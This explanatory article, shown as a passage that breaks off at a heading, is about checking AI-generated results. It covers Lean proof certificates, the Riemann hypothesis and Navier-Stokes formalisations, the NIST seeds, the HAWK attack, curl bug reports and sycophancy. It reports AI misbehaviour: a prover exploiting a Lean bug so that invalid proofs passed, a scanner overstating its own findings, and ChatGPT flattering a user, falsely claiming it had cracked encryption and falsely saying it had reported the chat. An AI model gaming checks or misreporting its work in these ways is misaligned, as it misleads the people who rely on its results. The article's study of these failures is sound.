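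Someone who hasn't proved a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then compiles the file with a warning, which lets people work on other parts, but everything built on that step remains unproved. A file can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, relies on three. One lets you swap two statements that imply each other, one lets you pick a member of any collection that isn't empty, and one lets you treat equivalent objects as equal, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, a file that adds other axioms assumes something rather than proving it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and also reveals any leftover `sorry`.

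A person has to read the list of axioms, the final statement, and the definitions that the statement uses, but not the lemmas in between or the definitions that appear only inside the proof. If a lemma were too weak to support a later step, the kernel would reject that step. In August 2026 Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip all of those intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

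### Statements that mean something else

Most research statements use far more elaborate definitions, and a wrong definition can still compile. One cause of such errors is that a Lean function must return a value for every input. Where mathematics gives no answer, Mathlib supplies a default, so 1 divided by 0 is 0. Experienced users know this and add the necessary conditions.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, construct an example where the default does damage. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which

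*x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*

has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 always works. If the book then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and claims that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, the claim refers to nothing. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. In a natural-looking translation, *n* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and Lean accepts the claim.

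A much larger failure happened in the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that the algebraic geometry statements Meta had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the faithfulness of the translations mainly with other AI models.

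Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics with perfect reliability. Whether some definitions refer to anything depends on whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and no program can decide that for every equation. So no translator can refuse in exactly the cases where it should. This matters less when relying on one theorem, because the reader only has to settle the few definitions in its statement.

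### Bugs and ways round the kernel

A fault in the checker could be worse than a bad definition. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts one proof of a contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement, including a famous conjecture.

In December 2025, Lean users discussed how far they could trust proofs from strangers and AI systems. Rute (2025) began the thread, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. One user, Niels Voss, listed the known ways to fool Lean, and only one entry concerned a fault in the kernel itself. Mario Carneiro found that fault in May 2025 while writing lean4lean, a second kernel, and Lean's developers patched it. Voss named no theorem that had depended on it.

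The other entries bypassed the kernel, and one of them affected published work. In version 4.9.0, a tactic that searches for a usable lemma could fail and leave a `sorry` behind with no warning. In April 2025 a user noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, exploited this bug and were invalid. Checking the axioms would have exposed them. A model can learn such a trick without intending to cheat, because training that rewards proofs for compiling also rewards exploiting a bug that makes bad proofs compile. Similarly, training on human approval rewarded persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

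The command `native_decide` is risky for a different reason. It relies on Lean's compiler, a much larger program, for part of the checking, and users have repeatedly found compiler bugs that let them prove contradictions with it. The AI company Harmonic used it in its solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded they were fine, though a bit scary.

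Compiling a Lean file also runs code that its author wrote. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project could spoil the verification or destroy the reader's files.

### What Lean's users ask for

Anyone who claims to have a Lean proof should publish a complete project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can compile it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains how to do this. For famous open problems, Rute proposed adding a challenge file, in which someone other than the prover states the theorem and puts `sorry` in place of the proof.

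The challenge file solves a problem with ordinary Lean files, which mix statements that readers must trust with proofs that they don't need to trust. Code near the top of a file can change the meaning of what comes below it, for example by redefining addition. SafeVerify and the Lean FRO's Comparator take the challenge and the submission separately and check that the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge and adds no axioms. The challenge can still misstate the problem, so people have to examine it, but they can do that before anyone has a proof to defend. Google DeepMind maintains a collection of open problems stated in Lean, which could become a source of challenge files once its definitions are cleaned up.

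In the same discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that it is much easier to confirm a proof of a well-known conjecture than to confirm that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint, because many people have examined the conjecture's formal statement. For the lemma, a referee has to check that the Lean and written versions match, which is very hard even when the author cooperates. In the autumn of 2026, two famous results provided examples of the two cases.

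### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) have real part 1/2, apart from an easily described set. The zeros govern how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis over about six weeks. He released a four-page note and roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, he admitted that his account of Claude's parts of the proof, drawn from a machine-written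 summary, "might make zero sense".

Every method in the earlier sections would be hard to use here. An expert would need almost seven years to read the draft at 100 pages a day, and Alpöge couldn't vouch for the parts he didn't understand. But the statement is short, and other people had written it before he started. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version for Mathlib 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s*, if zeta of *s* is zero, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib gives it a default there, and excluding 1 keeps that default from affecting the hypothesis.

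The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean FRO endorsed their announcement, which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, which ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describe. Together, the checkers covered the main ways a Lean proof can be misleading.

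| What could have been wrong | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | Two comparison tools matched all five main theorems to the intended statements |
| A step is missing, or the proof assumes something extra | The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Separately written checkers, including nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean, accepted the proof too |
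| Code in the files tampers with Lean | The proof also passed as an inert export, which keeps the checkers away from any malicious code in the source files |
| The published build is faulty | A rebuild on an isolated computer matched all 61.5 billion bytes |

According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the nanoda run took about 28 minutes and the con-leche run just over three. As of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted each of the 175,187 files but was still rechecking the complete export. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

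A panel of language models gains little from extra members because they tend to make the same mistakes. Proof-checking kernels are less likely to share mistakes, since different people have written them in different programming languages. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those guarantees depend on assumptions, but a false result would now get through only if several unrelated programs were faulty at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only in that case, which is true as long as the hypothesis is defined correctly.

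Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it when the checkers finished with Alpöge's 17 million lines.

The certificate covers exactly what the five theorems state. One extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but none covers the wider classes of L-functions that some versions of the generalised hypothesis include. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and those that need only the Dirichlet version no longer depend on a conjecture.

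Nobody has to understand the proof to use the theorem that way, and the work of understanding it has barely begun. Daniel Litt, who criticised the February First Proof submissions, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics, or a new link between distant fields. If Alpöge's code contains such an idea, people still have to find it.

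### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI published its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a 166-page paper and a repository of Lean code. The result shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. (Who deserves the credit is disputed.) OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, so a reader could easily conclude that Lean had checked the paper.

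Bastounis and colleagues set out to show why that doesn't follow, and began with the cubic from earlier in this section. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a wrong written proof of the theorem. In it, −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

and both factors are at least zero. Neither claim is true. At *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the correct roots, and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true all along, the Lean proof was sound, and the written proof was still wrong.

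In a second test, the written proof was correct, and the model again replaced it with a different one. This happens because of how people usually ask AI systems to formalise a proof. The system revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the right theorem, and no step compares the code's argument with the written one. If the written argument has a gap, the system can succeed only by finding another way to prove the theorem.

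They found the same kind of replacement in OpenAI's paper. Lemma 8.6 concerns functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function *F* whose average is zero, the lemma considers the function *φ* that satisfies

(√2 − 1) ∂*φ*/∂*y*₁ + ∂*φ*/∂*y*₂ = *F*,

and limits how large the derivatives of *φ* can be. In the paper, bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to control the first *m* derivatives of *φ*. The Lean version needs *m* + 5.

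The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), where a larger |*k*| means a faster wave. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by up to about (1 + |*k*|)^*m*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m* + 4). Multiplying the three factors leaves

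(1 + |*k*|)^(*m* + 1 − (*m* + 4)) = (1 + |*k*|)^−3.

The number of waves with |*k*| close to *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. With one derivative fewer, it would behave like the sum of 1/*r*, which is infinite, so four extra derivatives are just enough for this argument. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that requires a fifth extra derivative. This gives 1/*r*⁴ where the paper has 1/*r*³, so the series converges faster.

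The paper's estimate is strictly stronger than the code's, so Lean has not certified Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it. The final theorem is unaffected. The functions in question have derivatives of every order, so a fifth is always available, and the kernel accepted every later step using the weaker estimate.

A second mismatch is more substantial. To prove that two solutions of the equations must be identical, the paper bounds a quantity involving pressure. The code bounds the same quantity by a different argument and gets a different formula, and neither formula follows easily from the other. Bastounis and colleagues expect more mismatches, both in this proof and in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

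Hansen's team reached a narrower conclusion than some of the headlines suggest. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen: "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong". He did not say that it was right either. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the discrepancy, and that OpenAI confirmed it. Reed concludes that mathematicians must read the machine-generated code line by line before they trust the result. For the theorem this is a mistake, because the kernel has already checked the proof code and people need to examine only the statement, its definitions and the axioms.

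The objection is serious for the paper. Fabian Circelli, another member of the team, said that "this formalisation process is trying to replace peer review", but Lean can check a written argument only if someone has translated it faithfully. Someone who cites the breakdown theorem can rely on the code, but anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate for another problem has only the written argument above to support it and must check that in the ordinary way.

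People would also turn to the paper for its ideas, but they were already finding it hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. A model could translate the checked Lean proof back into English, but Lean can't check the translation either, so a person would have to compare it with the code.

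## How are results checked when there is no formal proof?

Lean can check a claim only if someone can express it in mathematics. It can't establish how a government agency chose a number in 1997, whether a reported flaw lets an attacker into a program, or which metals are dissolved in a liquid. People test claims like these against something outside the argument, such as a published number, a running program or a chemical reaction. The test can take from a second to several years.

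### The origin of the NIST seeds

Many websites prove their identity to browsers using elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the arithmetic of points on a curve. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published several standard curves, such as P-256, each with a 160-bit number called a seed. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that a public scrambling function, or hash, turns the seed into part of the curve's definition. Anyone can repeat that step and see that nobody chose the result directly. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which supplied the seeds, never explained them. If it secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until it found such a curve.

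The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke phrase. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Solinas told this story in 2015 but could not prove it, and that he died in 2023. That year Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, and the bounty eventually reached $36,864.

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a different answer in under half an hour. The model guessed that the NSA's software had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and it compared the seeds with 34 possible versions. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is typical of lrand48, a generator in the C programming language's libraries. Infobae puts the chance of such a coincidence at 1 in 5,810. This was a good clue but not proof, because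 the model had tried 34 versions and any of them could have matched by chance. The model then worked out the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backwards to find the numbers that had started it. Ten of these corresponded to dates between May 1997 and April 1998, as they would if the software had started the generator from the computer's clock.

A pseudorandom generator like lrand48 always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, so anyone can repeat the steps in Claude's answer. For P-256, the steps are to start from a particular second on 16 August 1997, split the output into blocks of 20 bytes (160 bits) and take block 1,842. According to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, steps like these reproduce all 160 bits of each seed.

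A wrong recipe would almost never match a seed by accident. The generator accepts about 4.3 billion starting numbers. Trying all of them with 34 versions of the generator, and taking the first 10,000 blocks from each, would give about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ candidates. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds, so the chance that at least one candidate matches a given seed is about 1 in 10³³. ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA* reports ten complete matches.

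The recipe is a certificate because anyone can check that it reproduces the seeds, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The seeds would still match even if the reasoning contained mistakes or the trace misdescribed how the model found the answer. Anthropic published its code along with every clock reading and block number, and ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה* reports that Valsorda reproduced the result.

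The match shows where the numbers came from. It also makes it much less likely that the NSA planted a weakness, but doesn't rule it out. A dishonest employee could still have tried many of the about 30 million possible starting times in that period and kept a convenient one. ENTER.CO adds that nobody knows why the software skipped some valid curves, though Anthropic considers deliberate selection implausible. The seed of one other curve, B-163, also remains unexplained.

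### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. An international team including Léo Ducas of Leiden University designed it to resist quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a NIST competition. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much better attack on it. A researcher who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography had worked on the attack with Claude Mythos Preview for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

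Part of the claim was easy to test because HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for other cryptographers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code was expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes to break it on a 96-core server. An attack works if the key it recovers produces signatures that HAWK's own checking procedure accepts, regardless of who devised the attack.

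Nobody can run the attack on the versions that the team proposed for real use. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years. Running the code therefore can't confirm the estimate, so experts had to read the mathematical argument behind it.

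HAWK's designers were among those experts. Anthropic sent them the attack in June, and they helped to verify it. Their verification is strong evidence because they knew the scheme best and had the most to lose by agreeing. Within about five hours of the announcement, the cryptographer Daniel Apon replied that the result had checked out independently. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, roughly 17 hours after the public post, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The designers had already had weeks to examine the mathematics, so 17 hours doesn't measure how long the check took.

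The team could have kept HAWK secure by making it larger, but it would no longer have been competitive. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that the underlying mathematics hadn't failed and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. It speeds up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, in a weakened form that has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen messages encrypted with the same key, so nobody can run it. Claude found the method in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic acknowledges that they weren't cryptographers. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that it isn't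 clear how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. He also finds that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing correct ones.

Running code can expose human mistakes too. On 25 June, four cryptographers published a stronger claim about HAWK: the computation needed for their own attack would grow only moderately as keys got longer. The claim depended on four assumptions that they considered very plausible but hadn't tested. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University spent two days building the attack with AI models. Ten days after the claim appeared, his paper *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) identified the fourth assumption as faulty.

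In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded at the smallest size, and none of 51 succeeded at twice that size. The second result is weak evidence, because at the earlier success rate 51 attempts would all fail about 70% of the time. Better evidence came from a quantity related to the number of attempts the attack needs. The original claim implied that the number of attempts would grow about eightfold when the size doubled, but this quantity grew about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. The attack's designers accepted the correction.

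### Reports of flaws in software

Most people who use AI to look for security flaws look for mistakes in ordinary programs. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and seven people handle its security reports.

A good report of a software fault includes a reproducer, a short program or input that triggers the fault. The maintainer, the person responsible for the software, runs it on a clean copy to see whether the program fails as described. This test exposes invented reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one in which the function said to be at fault didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the output from a debugging tool was made up.

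If the fault is real, the maintainer still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it, which would make it a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug. In May 2026, Stenberg received the results of a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. They listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) reports that curl's security team found one to be a low-severity vulnerability and another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were limitations that curl's documentation already describes. Stenberg, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, thought it "a little amusing" that the AI had confirmed its own findings.

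The share of valid reports has risen sharply, and so has the number of reports:

| Period | Reports received | Share that proved to be vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | About 5%, as of early July |
| Spring 2026 | About one a day | 15–16%, and another 30% were ordinary bugs |

The early figure for valid reports comes from CoClaw and the others from Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Over a full year, the 2025 rates would give about 175 reports and nine vulnerabilities, and the spring 2026 rates 365 reports and about 57 vulnerabilities. Maintainers went from reading 20 reports for each real vulnerability to six or seven.

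From 2019, curl paid people who found vulnerabilities. The bounty helped to uncover 87 of them and cost more than $100,000, but it attracted so much AI-generated junk that Stenberg ended it at the end of January 2026. When curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, the junk had gone, he writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Removing the reward may have put some people off, but Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools. His reason is that maintainers of many other projects, including some that don't use HackerOne, saw the same change, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. By October, he called the reports typically accurate, though much too wordy, in *ignore the slop* (2026).

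Better reports haven't reduced the work of checking them. In 2025, each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. In late October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At the 2025 rates, those would need 15 to 120 hours of work a day from a team of seven. The true figure may be higher, since Stenberg said in his October talk that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. A bogus crash can be dismissed quickly, but a real one requires working out who could exploit it.

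The maintainers do much of this work in their own time. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he needs more paying customers to pay people to work on curl. He doesn't expect his teammates to give up their weekends as he does, but several do. On 5 November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low in severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The project had asked for the scan, and the findings came with reproducers (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic paid for the search, but curl's team still had to judge the results. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, partly so that others can help (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

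### Whether AI agents use their own evidence

A maintainer can run a reproducer in minutes, but many scientific claims need a laboratory experiment. AI agents can now run some experiments, but an experiment is useful only if the agent takes account of the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested whether agents do this in more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. They used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each with two kinds of agent software. In one task, the agent had to identify metals in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for colour changes. In another, it had to work out a hidden electrical circuit by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. In a third, it had to operate a real microscope.

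The researchers then examined a sample of the reasoning traces (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a trace as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and did not use it. It put forward a hypothesis that it never tested in 53%, and revised a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. To check the labels, human experts also annotated 25 of the traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time.

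The 68% figure includes agents that ignored just one result, and it isn't a failure rate. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of traces, on procedural tasks such as running a simulation, where they scored best. They ignored it in 60% of traces on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses, and even the best combination of model and software scored below 60% on the hardest of these tasks in chemistry. The labels also depend on what the model wrote, and a model may use a result without mentioning it, as models in the hint experiments did with hints. All three models are well behind the best current ones.

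A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with Claude agents on 22 data-analysis tasks. When the data were shuffled or their entries renamed, the agents' answers matched the original answers 98% of the time, the same rate as when an unchanged task was run twice. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing and often gave the same answer anyway. They often kept it even when the evidence pointed the other way.

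These agents were probably answering partly from general knowledge and presenting the answer as a finding from the data, which is hard to spot when the answer is right. Anyone who has the data can try the same test. In a drug trial, for example, they could swap the labels on the treated and untreated patients and run the agent again. If it still reports that the drug works, its conclusion probably didn't come from the trial.

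*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined where agents go wrong. In a controlled simulation, agents could often get a faulty system working again without identifying the cause of the fault, even though most sessions had already produced the evidence needed to tell the possible causes apart. The agents interpreted single pieces of evidence well and could pick out the decisive observation once the researchers told them what each cause predicted, but they couldn't work out those predictions themselves. The simulation can't show how often this happens in real biology, but it suggests that it would be useful for a person to write down what each explanation predicts before reading the agent's conclusion.

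Developers can also make an agent's use of evidence easier to follow. The system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) has the agent give each hypothesis an initial probability and link every later change to a particular result. A reader can then find the experiment behind a change and repeat it. The agent assigns the probabilities itself, so they don't show that it weighed the results correctly.

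## What should a person do when a chatbot says they have made a discovery?

Many people who get a striking result from a chatbot can't read a proof or run an experiment, and their only assessment of the result comes from the same chatbot. After a long conversation, that assessment is worth very little. But amateurs with chatbots have made real discoveries, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every such claim.

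### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption behind global payments. The New York Times obtained his ChatGPT history and reported the story that August, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

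The conversation began after Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and they moved on to number theory and physics. When he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought the replies changed here from fairly accurate to flattering. ChatGPT later called a vague idea of his about numbers and time "revolutionary". At midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

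Over the following days, the idea gained a name, chronoarithmics, and a long list of uses. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT reported that it had run simulations and cracked industry-standard encryption. It had started by writing real programs, but when these made little progress, it falsely claimed to have succeeded.

ChatGPT then urged Brooks to warn people and drafted messages to computer security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. It also suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. Brooks phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as well. The only person who responded, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof that the attacks worked. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others' silence was a sign of how serious the findings were. It also told him several times, falsely, that it had reported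 their conversation to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025), in *AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, which describes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's analysis of the chats.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described the work to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it admitted the discovery wasn't real. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI.

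A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic. We can't tell from one case how much of what happened was due to Brooks and how much to the chatbot, but parts of the mechanism don't require the user to be ill.

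### Why fifty reassurances were worth so little

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training on human ratings, since people tend to rate praise highly. In April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

Suppose someone thinks an idea has odds of 1 to 1,000 of being right, and believes that a chatbot approves 80% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. On those assumptions, each approval multiplies the odds by four, so five approvals make them about even (4⁵ is 1,024). But if the chatbot in fact approves whatever this person brings to it, the odds should stay at 1 to 1,000, even after fifty approvals. The person underestimated how often the chatbot approves wrong ideas.

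*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) tested this idea with simulated users who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability but didn't know that the chatbot might be flattering them. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but this happened more often as sycophancy increased. A simulation can't show how often this happens to real users.

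*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in the logs it studied ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The logs come from conversations that went badly wrong, so 37.5% isn't the rate in ordinary use.

The length of the conversation adds to the problem. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so over 90% of the transcript was the model's own output. Its new replies built on its earlier claims that the work was revolutionary. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene, and advice to get some sleep doesn't fit a scene about a world-changing discovery.

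To test whether another model would have done better, The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined. Gemini had rejected the discovery when Brooks described it in the first message of a new conversation, so starting fresh probably mattered more than changing models.

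Someone who opens a new chat to get a second opinion may get one that earlier chats have already shaped. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a memory feature, on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

Brooks couldn't test the work himself. Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the Times, said that they mixed up precise mathematical terms with their informal meanings, which is a warning sign to a mathematician. He also said that a model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". Brooks saw long, neatly numbered replies and reports of successful tests. His friends, who couldn't judge the work either, were excited too.

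### Checks that don't depend on the first chatbot

In September 2025, eggsyntax posted a guide for people in this position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The guide argues that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, and suggests starting with a check that takes a few minutes.

The first step is to give a written description of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account, with memory and personalisation switched off. The new model then has to assess the claim without seeing the earlier praise. A different model may also catch errors that the first one would miss, though models share many of their errors.

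The guide's prompt doesn't say whose work it is, because models often validate work that a user presents as their own, much as a professor's opinion swayed them in the hint experiments. The prompt also says that some projects of this kind are interesting and new while others come from people who have been fooled, and asks which this one is, so either answer is acceptable.

The person should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, because it is easy to find reasons to discount a disappointing answer afterwards. They should not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably argue that it is wrong.

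The second step is to make a specific, measurable prediction from the idea, record it publicly, and run an experiment that could show it to be false. The result then doesn't depend on what any model writes. Brooks's claim about encryption would have been easy to test this way, even without understanding the mathematics. A friend could have encrypted a sentence with standard software, kept the key, and sent him the scrambled text. If the method worked, Brooks could have read the sentence.

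It also matters whether someone has already had the idea. The guide's prompt includes the question of whether the work is new, but a commenter pointed out that models answer yes too easily and suggested having the model search for earlier work instead. A search that finds nothing is better evidence, though still not conclusive. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price learned this on Christmas morning 2025, when Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now made this mistake twice, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

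The guide recommends approaching experts only after these steps, partly because the results give them something to look at.

### Objections to the checklist

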